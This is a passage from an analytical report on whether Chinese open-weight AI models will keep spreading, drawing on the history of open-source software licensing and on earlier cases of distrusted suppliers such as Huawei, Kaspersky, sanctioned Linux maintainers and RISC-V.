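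OpenRouter's figures show no decline in the use of Chinese models after the DHS order became public. Their share of tokens was slightly higher in late November than in September. They also held the top four places over the 30 days to 18 November, with DeepSeek first, according to Global Times. This is weak evidence about the order's effect, because the order doesn't apply to private companies and had been in force since July. OpenRouter's customers are also worldwide, and few are likely to be American federal contractors.

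Companies seem to react more to what governments might do next than to existing rules. Cursor may phase out Chinese models and OMNIUX hesitated over Qwen, although neither faced a rule against the model it was using or considering. Lindy, however, moved to DeepSeek in June, two months after the House inquiry began. Three companies are too few to show which reaction is more common.

Of the restrictions, limits on American services are most strongly associated with adoption. DeepSeek's share is highest where people can't easily get ChatGPT, such as in China, Belarus and Russia. These limits apply to the whole public and remove the most popular alternative. A ban on DeepSeek in the United States should change much less, because few American consumers use it. No government has yet tried banning Chinese weights. Such a ban would be a bigger shock to American software companies, which send Chinese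 models at least a third of their OpenRouter tokens.

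## How did open-source software fare against proprietary rivals, and does the comparison hold?

Ordinary competition will probably decide how far open-weight models spread, unless governments ban Chinese weights. Open-source software has competed with paid products for more than thirty years, with mixed results. Linux runs most internet servers but few desktop computers. Android runs most phones, but Google keeps the most profitable parts closed. Open-source databases are widely used, but Oracle still earns billions from its proprietary ones.

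### Linux, Android and the databases

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of the Linux operating system in 1991. At the time, companies that needed a powerful server usually bought one from Sun, IBM or Hewlett-Packard, running the maker's own version of Unix, an older operating system. Most desktop computers ran Microsoft's software. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) quotes an estimate that Linux had between 7 and 21 million users by about 2000. By then, many observers saw it as a leading challenger to Windows on personal computers.

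Linux mostly replaced Unix. All 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers have run Linux since November 2017, and more than half of the customer computing on Microsoft's cloud runs on it too. On desktops, Linux had a share of about 4% in 2025, compared with roughly 70% for Windows. Lerner and Tirole noticed that open-source programs spread furthest among sophisticated users. Server administrators could put up with thin documentation and fix the code, but most office workers couldn't.

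Companies soon paid for most of the work on Linux. IBM said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, because it sold the servers and consulting that went with it. By 2017, unpaid volunteers wrote fewer than a tenth of the changes to the kernel, the core of the system. Employees of companies such as Intel and Red Hat wrote most of the rest.

Google bought the start-up Android in 2005, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008, a year after the iPhone. About seven in ten smartphones in use in 2025 ran Android, and nearly all the others ran Apple's iOS, but Apple earned more money from apps. Google paid for nearly all of Android's development because it earns most of its money from advertising and wanted phones on which nobody could block its search engine.

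Anyone can copy Android's basic code, but Google's app store, maps and other services are closed, and a phone maker needs Google's permission to install them. Amazon released a phone in 2014 that ran its own version of Android without these services, and stopped selling it about a year later. The phone had other problems, including its price, but Huawei also struggled abroad after losing Google's services in 2019. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for preventing phone makers that wanted its apps from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. Android does well without Google's services mainly in China, where they are unavailable and phone makers run their own app stores.

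Neither open-source nor proprietary databases have clearly won. PostgreSQL grew out of a publicly funded research project that began at Berkeley in 1986, and many companies now pay people to work on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do so partly because they sell it as a cloud service. MySQL came from a Swedish company that sold licences and support. Sun bought that company in 2008 for about $1 billion, and Oracle, the leading seller of proprietary databases, acquired MySQL when it bought Sun in 2010. In 2025 the DB-Engines popularity ranking put Oracle's database first, followed by MySQL, Microsoft's SQL Server and PostgreSQL. The ranking uses signals such as web searches and job adverts, so it doesn't measure revenue. Many of Oracle's customers have decades of software built around its database and would find it expensive to switch.

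### Why companies paid for free software

Lerner and Tirole wrote when economists still found it odd that programmers and companies gave code away. They argue that programmers can build a reputation, since anyone, including future employers, can see who wrote which part of an open program. Their main explanation for companies is that open-source software can increase demand for the complementary products they sell. Intel, for example, would gain if Linux replaced Windows, because buyers would have more to spend on chips.

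They expect a company to publish code it already owns mainly when it is too small to compete using that code or is falling behind the leader, as many open-weight developers are.

This kind of support is limited because rivals share the benefits of whatever one company pays for, so each has a reason to let others pay. Lerner and Tirole expected corporate support to stay small unless the companies that benefit form a consortium. Such support also requires a program made of separate parts that people can improve without much contact with one another. Netscape published much of its browser's code in 1998 but received only about two dozen contributions from outsiders in the first year, largely because the code was too tangled. It had to restructure the program before outsiders could help much.

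Even in successful projects, a few people do most of the work. Lerner and Tirole cite a count of 3,149 projects in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote 72% of the code.

### Why a free rival can fail to displace a paid one

Some Linux supporters expected that many users would find and fix problems faster than any company could, and that Windows would eventually lose. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) tested this idea in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* with a theoretical model of two sellers, only one of which seeks a profit.

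In each period a new group of users, whose size is set at 1, chooses between Windows, at a price, and Linux, which is free. Both systems get better as more people use them, because users report faults and other companies write software for popular systems. The effect of past users fades at a rate δ. If y_W and y_L are the numbers of past users who still count, the quality of the two systems depends on

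y = y_W − s·y_L

where s is greater than 1 because Linux learns faster from each user. When y rises, Windows becomes more valuable and Linux less so. The two are equally good at a level called y₀. Windows starts above y₀, and if it ever fell to that level nobody would pay for it. The main result is that Microsoft can stay in the market for good if

y₀ < 1/δ

The right-hand side is the largest user base Windows could sustain. If Microsoft gave Windows away, it would win every new user, and its base would grow until its gain of 1 each period equalled its loss of δ·y_W, at y_W = 1/δ. If Windows would be worse than Linux even with that many users, Microsoft has to leave the market. Otherwise it can survive by keeping its price low enough.

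Linux's learning speed, s, doesn't appear in the condition. Linux can learn very quickly from each user and still improve slowly if Microsoft's pricing leaves it with few users.

Suppose that a fifth of the past base fades each period (δ = 0.2), that y₀ is 3 and that Linux learns three times as fast as Windows. The largest possible base is 5, which is above y₀, so Windows can survive. But if Microsoft set the price that earned the most today, half of each new group would choose Linux, y would fall towards −5, and Windows would be finished once y fell below 3. To stay ahead in the long run, Microsoft has to win more than 90% of each group, or more than 96% if Linux learned nine times as fast. Faster learning by Linux therefore forces Microsoft to charge less but doesn't drive it out.

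Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show that Linux can push Microsoft out if enough buyers refuse Windows at any price and Linux improves quickly with use. In their example, this takes 10% of buyers, or 4% if Linux improves nine times as fast. A small number of buyers who distrust a provider's country could therefore have a disproportionate effect. If a few governments refused American closed models on principle, open rivals would gain users that no discount could win back. Buyers who refuse Chinese weights have the opposite effect, because they protect the closed developers.

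The paper offers a little evidence for this from 22 countries. In 2001, Linux sold better relative to Windows on servers in the 10 countries where government organisations promoted open-source software. The sample is small, and governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular. Across 45 countries, Linux also did somewhat worse where software piracy was common, though this result is statistically weak. Pirated copies cost users almost nothing and still added to Windows' user base. The free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which their owners offer deliberately, may do the same for closed models.

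Buyers' expectations also matter, because people who plan to use a system for years will choose the one they expect to be better later. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, encouraged doubts about Linux by asking who would carry on its work if a lead developer moved on. Buyers can reasonably ask who would continue work on a Chinese developer's open models if it stopped publishing its weights.

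The model fits the desktop market, where Windows stayed ahead of Linux. Windows' loss to Linux on many servers is harder to explain by price alone. One possible reason is that a company running hundreds of thousands of servers has a strong incentive to avoid a licence fee on each one, which would make the large cloud companies committed Linux users.

### Companies that closed what they had opened

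Some software companies published a program's code and sold services around it. Cloud companies could then offer the same program as a service without paying them, much as Microsoft now hosts DeepSeek's models. Between 2018 and 2024, four well-known software companies responded by replacing their open-source licences with ones that still let people read the code but restricted competing commercial use.

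| Company and product | Licence change | Copy that others continued | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | No lasting one | None known |
| Elastic, maker of the search program Elasticsearch | Early 2021 | OpenSearch, by Amazon, April 2021 | August 2024 |
| HashiCorp, maker of Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | August 2023 | OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation, August 2023 | None known |
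| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | Valkey, under the Linux Foundation, March 2024 | May 2025 |

All four gave much the same reason. MongoDB, which had spent about $300 million on research and development over the previous decade, complained in its *Server Side Public License FAQ* that cloud vendors can easily "capture all the value but contribute nothing back". HashiCorp's co-founder Armon Dadgar likewise criticised vendors that used open-source work for their own goals without contributing much, according to Computing's *HashiCorp drops open source for 'source available'*. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), a study for the open-source measurement project CHAOSS, adds that investors were pressing such companies for better returns.

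MongoDB wrote a licence, the SSPL, that requires anyone selling the licensed software as a service to publish the code for the whole service. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, to approve the SSPL, but eventually gave up, according to RedMonk. Elastic and Redis later adopted the SSPL alongside other restrictive licences, although Redis had promised in 2018 that its core program would always keep its open licence.

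The licensing changes did not clearly improve revenue. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which had all changed their terms. Revenue kept growing afterwards, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable.

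Steady growth could still mean the licence changes worked, if cloud companies would otherwise have taken more and more customers, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the changes. Only three companies have figures from both before and after, because Confluent changed its licence before it published any accounts. Those three were also RedMonk's clients, although the finding doesn't favour them.

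Elastic says that its licence change worked, because Amazon committed itself to OpenSearch and customers stopped confusing the two companies' products. Redis's chief executive is more ambivalent. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) writes that the company succeeded in making Amazon and Google maintain their own version, but hurt its relationship with its community. Neither company went back to its old terms, but both added the AGPL, an open-source licence under which a company that modifies the program and offers it over a network must share its changes.

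### What happened to the forks

A fork is a copy of a program that other people develop separately. Foster studied who contributed code to three of these programs and their forks. In the year before Redis changed its licence, 12 regular contributors from companies other than Redis made 54% of the changes. In the six months after the licence change, no outsider contributed regularly. Valkey, a fork of Redis, had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies in its first six months, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

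Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose when they changed their licences. Elastic's own employees wrote at least 95% of the new lines of code in Elasticsearch both before and after the change. Amazon therefore had to build a new team for OpenSearch, with only a handful of people who knew the code. OpenTofu started with nobody who had worked on Terraform, yet 31 people from 11 organisations became regular contributors in its first year. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of OpenTofu's new lines.

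Developers are still working on Valkey more than two years later. The Linux Foundation's *Valkey Enhances Efficiency, Security, and Modular Performance with 9.1 Release* (2026) reports more than 80 contributors to the version released in May. It is less clear how many Redis users have moved to Valkey. A survey of only 151 people found that 75% of Redis users were testing, considering or using it, but that figure doesn't show how many had adopted it. Computing's *Database dust-up* also notes that Percona, which contributes to Valkey, commissioned the survey.

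### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Thousands of people can improve Linux because each change is a readable piece of text that a maintainer can accept or reject. Training adjusts a model's weights together, and no one can review a change to them line by line. Averaging the weights of closely related models sometimes works well, but it is a crude way to combine work, so outsiders contribute mostly around the model.

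A developer that publishes weights therefore misses one of the main benefits of open-source development. *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (Singh, Ramasubbu and colleagues, 2026) followed 977 American technology companies from 2001 to 2025. Those that began developing software openly on GitHub raised their gross margin by 4% to 5% on average compared with similar companies. Part of the gain came from higher revenue per employee, but that part appeared only when outsiders did at least about 35% of the work. Gross margin usually excludes research spending, the largest cost of making a model, so a similar gain for a model developer wouldn't show that a release had paid for the training.

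Open-weight models differ less from open-source software than a comparison with Linux suggests, because many open-source programs were also the work of one company. Elasticsearch, which Elastic wrote almost alone and gave away, is a closer precedent for DeepSeek's models than Linux. Elastic changed its terms when others profited from its work, which isn't encouraging for anyone who relies on DeepSeek.

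New versions of a model also cost more than new versions of a program. Each release of Linux keeps most of the code from the last one, so a small group can keep developing a program for years. A developer can sometimes train an existing model further, but a big improvement usually requires a new training run. Habibi put the cost of pre-training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and the largest runs have grown since. MongoDB's $300 million over ten years is small next to the more than $7 billion that DeepSeek has reportedly raised. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying of open models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

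In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, people go on improving Linux without pay and Linux can't go bankrupt, whereas DeepSeek can, and it was still losing money in 2026. But their theory also shows that a yearly development cost makes the seller of the paid product more likely to leave the market, and closed AI developers have very large development costs.

A copy of Linux also costs little to run on a computer the user already has. A large model needs expensive chips, so most people rent it from a host, which is then in the position Amazon had with Elasticsearch. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, like Redis's 2024 licence, requires cloud companies to sign a commercial agreement. Amazon and Google joined a fork of Redis instead. Hosts can't do that with K3, because Moonshot never published it under more generous terms. They can keep an older Kimi model or switch to one from DeepSeek, whose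 licence requires no such agreement. Moonshot can probably charge hosts only while K3 is clearly better than those models.

### How fast models age

AI models also become outdated much faster than operating systems, which changes the result of the Linux model. If past users of an operating system matter for ten years on average, δ is 0.1 a year and the user base can be at most ten years' worth of new users. If past users of an AI model matter for only six months on average, δ is 2 a year and the base can be at most half a year's worth. A seller that depended on its user base would then be far easier to push out.

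By that reasoning, free models should already have driven out OpenAI and Anthropic. They haven't, probably because closed developers owe their lead mainly to spending on training and only partly to feedback from users. In the Linux model's terms, y₀ is below zero, meaning buyers would prefer the closed model even if it had no more users than its rival. The closed model then meets the condition for survival however quickly old users stop mattering. But if open-weight developers erased that lead, closed developers' existing customers would protect them less than Microsoft's did, because many can switch models in days, though ChatGPT's users may be slower to leave.

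Because models become outdated quickly, a fork of a model is also much weaker than a fork of a program. Valkey, a fork of Redis, started out equal to it and could keep up because its contributors knew how to write the next version. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, other companies could keep adapting V4-Pro for law, medicine or Japanese, but its general abilities would improve far more slowly than those of new models. Developers already abandon older weights quickly, as they did with Mistral's early models. To keep up, a group of companies would have to pay for new training runs. Competitors share the cost of code through the Linux Foundation, but the companies that signed Microsoft's letter in July promised no money for weights.

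An old model can still be useful, however. RedMonk argues that buyers need a model that is good enough, not the best one, and that open-weight models have now reached the level at which closed models became widely useful in November 2025. Airbnb could keep summarising support calls with today's Qwen for years. Companies that want an agent to take over harder work each year would notice a lack of updates much sooner.

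Because models age quickly, delaying their open release is also more valuable to developers. HashiCorp's new licence turns each version into open-source software after four years, by which time a model would be obsolete. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. The shortest estimates of the lag are about 100 days, so a developer that waits that long could keep most of a new model's commercial value and still call it open.

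### What carries over to models

An open product can win one layer of a market while other companies earn most of the money. Android is on most phones, and Google earns its money from the search engine and app store on top of it. Amazon charges for cloud services that run on Linux. Open-weight models are taking a similar place inside products such as Cursor's Composer 2 and Airbnb's support system, whose owners keep the customers. Qwen's or Kimi's share of tokens can therefore grow while revenue rises at OpenAI and Anthropic and the companies that trained the open models earn very little.

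The history of open-source sponsors also helps in judging which AI developers will stay open. IBM, Intel and Google kept paying for open software that helped them sell something else. MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis depended on selling the software itself, and all four restricted it once others sold it too. RedMonk similarly calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Nvidia most resembles IBM and Intel. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which mainly sell access to their own models, are more like Elastic, and Alibaba is somewhere in between.

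The pattern has exceptions. Meta doesn't depend on selling models and still kept its best one closed, while Elastic and Redis returned to open licences once their largest rivals had their own forks. Chinese developers may also have state support that Elastic never had. RedMonk says that Beijing helps to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund, although ChinaTalk doubted in April that the state would pay enough to keep models open. A government can keep funding open models that lose money, but it can also stop for reasons unrelated to sales.

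## What happened when earlier technology suppliers lost trust because of their country?

In four earlier cases, a country's law or reputation mattered more than the quality of its technology. Customers generally kept what was already public but lost what a supplier had to keep delivering, such as updates and apps.

| Case | What people could still use | What stopped | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
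| Huawei, cut off from Google in 2019 | Android's open-source code | Google's apps and updates, then advanced chips | A company that loses closed American models but has downloaded gpt-oss |
| Kaspersky, barred from US agencies in 2017 and the US market in 2024 | Installed copies, which soon went out of date | Updates, sales and support | DeepSeek's app or paid interface |
| Russian maintainers, removed from Linux in 2024 | All of Linux's code | Their say over changes | A developer under US sanctions whose weights are already public |
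| RISC-V, moved to Switzerland in 2020 | The whole standard | Nothing | None yet |

### Huawei without Google

The US government put Huawei, then one of the world's largest phone makers, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to Libnanews' *RISC-V*. This meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. Google stopped providing Android updates and its own apps, including Maps, Gmail and the Play Store. Huawei could still build phones on Android's open-source code, as Statista notes.

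China blocks most Google services, so Huawei's loss of Google's apps mattered mainly abroad. According to the research firm IDC, Huawei's phone sales outside China fell by 36%, from about 100 million in 2019 to about 64 million in 2020. Its sales in China fell by 11%, from about 141 million to about 125 million. Foreign buyers were still using Huawei's older phones, which had Google's apps. Counterpoint Research found that the three P30 models from 2019 were the most used Huawei phones in March 2021. The newer P40 models, which lacked the apps, were not in the top five.

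Huawei's phone sales in China fell sharply only after a second US measure. In 2020 the US government stopped chip factories that use American technology from making advanced chips for the company, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. Huawei still had 38% of the Chinese smartphone market in the last quarter of 2019, seven months after losing Google. A year later it had 22%, and its quarterly sales there had fallen from 33.3 million phones to 18.8 million (Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021)).

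The research firm Omdia estimated that Huawei's worldwide phone sales then fell from 189.7 million in 2020 to 35 million in 2021 (reported in Online News Technology, *Huawei loses more than 80% of its market share during 2021*, 2022). This drop overstates the damage, because Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand in late 2020 and Honor's later sales no longer counted as Huawei's.

Honor's recovery suggests that phone buyers hadn't turned against Chinese brands in general. Huawei had to sell the brand to free it from American restrictions, according to S&P Global. Within three quarters Honor had solved its chip shortage and was selling phones in every price range, Digitimes found. Honor was still Chinese, and so were Xiaomi and Transsion, whose sales grew by more than 30% in 2021. The US government's distrust affected buyers indirectly, because some Huawei phones lacked Google's apps and Huawei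 couldn't make others.

Huawei offered its own system, HarmonyOS, as a replacement. Early versions ran Android apps, and Huawei dropped that support only in its 2024 version, five years after it lost access to Google's apps. By then it had regained a large share of the Chinese market with phones that used Chinese-made chips. It had no comparable recovery abroad, where customers still expected Google's apps.

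A company that downloads a model depends on far fewer other companies than Huawei did. A phone is of little use without apps from thousands of other companies, while the only other software a model needs is a server program, which is usually free. Chips are a closer parallel, because a government can restrict the AI chips that companies need to run models themselves, whichever country the model comes from.

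The comparison with Android is too optimistic about access to later versions of open-weight models. Google kept publishing Android's basic code after 2019, and Huawei could use it like anyone else, but OpenAI and DeepSeek can stop publishing weights at any time.

### The case against Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Moscow company that sells antivirus software. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to find its products on their systems, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The department cited the company's ties to Russian intelligence agencies and antivirus software's wide access to a computer's files (C4ISRNET's *DHS gives agencies 90 days to purge all Kaspersky products* (2017)). Kaspersky offered to let American officials examine its source code.

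The most specific public allegation came a month later, when American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had flagged such files as malware and copied them, but said the company had deleted them and shared them with nobody.

The ban on sales to everyone in the United States, in June 2024, rested on what Kaspersky could do. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), the argument has three steps:

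- Russian law obliges the company to help the security service when asked, which Kaspersky did not dispute.
- Antivirus software runs in the core of the operating system, so it can read almost anything on the machine.
- Kaspersky sends frequent updates, so it could add malicious code to some machines or withhold protection from them.

Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could not link the data they saw to individuals. It already processed North American users' threat data on Swiss servers, and it proposed further safeguards. Commerce rejected them because employees in Russia would still write and have access to the software, and because the company's leaders could change an internal policy at any time. Commerce put its detailed answers in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check them. Kaspersky denied being a threat, and TechRadar's *Kaspersky antivirus still being used in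 US despite ban* remarks that the government hadn't really backed up its claims.

The argument from capability is sound, but it also applies to the United States. American law can compel American companies to hand over data, so a European government could use the same reasoning against American security software.

Kaspersky closed its American business in July 2024 and sent out an update that replaced its software on almost all American devices with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. This kept customers protected, but it also supported the argument against the company by showing that Kaspersky could install new software on their machines remotely.

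### What happened to Kaspersky's sales

Kaspersky lost customers in the United States and found others elsewhere. It reported that in 2018, the first full year after the federal order, its sales fell by 25% in North America but rose by 6% in Europe and by 27% in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. Total revenue was $726 million that year and reached a record $822 million in 2024, the year of the full ban. Kaspersky (2026) reported revenue of $836 million for 2025. Sales to consumers outside the United States fell by 3% in 2025, despite growth of 16% in Russia and neighbouring countries.

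These are the company's own figures, and a count by Bitsight, an American security firm, looks much worse. The number of organisations whose computers Bitsight detected contacting Kaspersky's update servers fell from nearly 22,000 in April 2024 to 8,000 at the end of November, SC Media UK reported, with steep falls in countries that had no ban. Kaspersky disputes the data. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if the company lost many small Western customers while earning more from large ones in friendlier markets.

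Only about a tenth of that fall seems to have come from American organisations. More than 1,000 of them, or 40% of the earlier American users, were still connecting after the ban (ITPro's *Almost half of US organizations still using Kaspersky, researchers claim*). About 1,500 of the original 2,500 or so would therefore have left, compared with 14,000 worldwide. A ban in a large market can apparently put off customers in other countries, though we can't tell how many of those customers were subsidiaries or suppliers of American companies.

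Kaspersky's software resembles DeepSeek's app far more than DeepSeek's weights, because it sent data out and took instructions in, which self-hosted weights don't do. But two of the Commerce Department's concerns do apply to weights. The first is resale under another name, which the department banned because users would be less likely to know where the code came from. Cursor's customers had the same problem with Composer 2. The second is that inspection does little to resolve security concerns. Kaspersky's offer to share its source code didn't prevent the ban, and weights are harder to inspect than code.

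### The Russian maintainers of Linux

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers, the people who review changes to particular parts of the kernel. The only reason he gave was "various compliance requirements", according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*. Linus Torvalds backed the removal and refused to reverse it.

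After several days of angry debate, another maintainer, James Bottomley, published a summary of the legal advice. Nobody could be a maintainer if their employer was on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, or was owned or controlled by a company on it. The rule concerned employers, not nationality, and anyone who could prove that their employer wasn't on the list could return (heise's *Dismissed Linux maintainers*). American law mattered because Linux's servers and many of its maintainers are in the United States. Huawei's developers kept their places because Huawei is on the Entity List, a separate list with narrower effects.

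The Russians' existing code stayed in Linux, and people in Russia could still download all of it, but the Russians lost influence over later versions. Serge Semin, who had written most of the code that lets Linux run on Russia's Baikal processors, was one of the 11. He wrote in a farewell message that his motivation to volunteer had "simply vanished" (*Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin*). Nobody took over his work, and in April 2026 Torvalds accepted the first changes that delete the Baikal code (It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel*).

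Sanctions weren't the only reason for the deletion. Shevchenko (2026) told another developer in *PCI* that the Baikal code was "never fully added to begin with", and the company had shipped only 85,000 processors by the end of 2024. The effect on users is mild. Alexey Smirnov, who chairs the Russian software company Basalt SPO, said in www1.ru's *Linux Disables Support for "Baikal T-1" Chips* (2026) that users can stay on an older version of Linux, or Russian companies can copy the deleted code into new versions.

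This case helps in judging what US sanctions on a Chinese AI developer would do. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (January 2025) explains that the Treasury appears to treat open-source code as "informational material", which most sanctions programmes exempt. An American developer may therefore receive existing code from a sanctioned company, but signing a contract with the company is illegal. Discussing improvements to the code with the company's staff could also be illegal, because it could count as providing a service. The foundation adds that the Treasury has never given clear guidance on open source.

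If the same reasoning applied to weights, Airbnb could keep downloading Qwen even if the Treasury sanctioned Alibaba, but it couldn't ask Alibaba's engineers for help. Weights are not source code, though, and the Treasury may treat them differently.

Of the four cases, Linux best matches what happens to copies people already have. It is a poor guide to later development, because hundreds of companies kept developing Linux without the Russians, and outsiders couldn't easily do the same for DeepSeek's models.

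### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

Every processor has an instruction set, the commands that software uses to control it. Intel and the British company Arm charge for theirs, while RISC-V, which researchers at Berkeley began in 2010, is free for anyone to build on. A foundation registered in the US state of Delaware managed the standard from 2015.

In November 2019 Calista Redmond, chief executive of the RISC-V Foundation, announced that the foundation would move to Switzerland, although the US government had not restricted RISC-V. Members around the world had told the foundation that they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not American, according to Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Krste Asanović, one of RISC-V's creators, recalled that India, Europe and Japan had worried about American control as much as China had (Feng 2026, *Amid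 U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk*).

The existing standard was already public and free of export controls, so the move, completed in March 2020, mainly protected work on later versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that Washington can no longer restrict what the organisation publishes or whether Chinese companies take part. Washington can only restrict American companies' participation, which would mostly hurt those companies.

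The move seems to have reassured members. The organisation had about 325 paying members in 2019 and more than 4,500 in March 2026, according to Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry’s power balance*. The later figure includes academics, and membership rules changed with the move, so the real growth is smaller than it looks. Nvidia and Google still work alongside Huawei and Alibaba. An Alibaba vice-president said in July 2026 that companies worldwide were still building a single system (Shen (2026), in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). But RISC-V is also cheap, and it might have grown just as much if the organisation had stayed in Delaware.

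The organisation's neutral address reassured people who feared Washington but worried those who feared Beijing, and American politicians now trust it less than before. In November 2023, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about China's role (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). In July 2026, Indiana state legislator Christopher Judy proposed barring companies on the Entity List from leadership posts in the organisation (Judy, *Washington’s chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*).

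Kaspersky also turned to Switzerland, moving data there, but this did not persuade the Commerce Department. Its engineers stayed in Russia, whereas RISC-V's members write their standard together and anyone can read it, so no single government can force a hidden change into it. DeepSeek would look more like Kaspersky if it registered a Swiss foundation to hold its licence but kept training its models in Hangzhou.

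A closer match to RISC-V would be a model that companies from several countries train together under a neutral body. That would be much harder to organise, because RISC-V is a document that members can improve with meetings and staff time, while a model would require them to pay for training runs.

### How long customers took to leave

Few customers left quickly, even when they had a good replacement. Antivirus programs are easy to swap, and Kaspersky's American customers had three months' notice before updates ended on 29 September 2024. Two months later, Bitsight found that 40% of the organisations had still not switched. It also found 19 American government agencies still connecting to Kaspersky's servers, seven years after the federal order, though some may be state or local bodies that the order didn't cover. The ban carried no penalty for people who kept software they already had.

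Companies that lose access to new versions of a downloaded model will probably be slower still to switch. An antivirus program without updates misses new viruses within days, so its users have a strong reason to leave. Users of an old model don't face that pressure, and neither do people who keep an old version of Linux on a Baikal chip. The 18 months between Semin's removal and the first deletions of Baikal code may therefore be a better guide to how quickly they will switch than Kaspersky's deadlines.

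Leftover copies of an open-weight model would also be harder to find. Bitsight could count Kaspersky's remaining users because their computers kept contacting the company for updates. A self-hosted DeepSeek model sends no such requests, so the same method would find none of the copies that American agencies must now remove.
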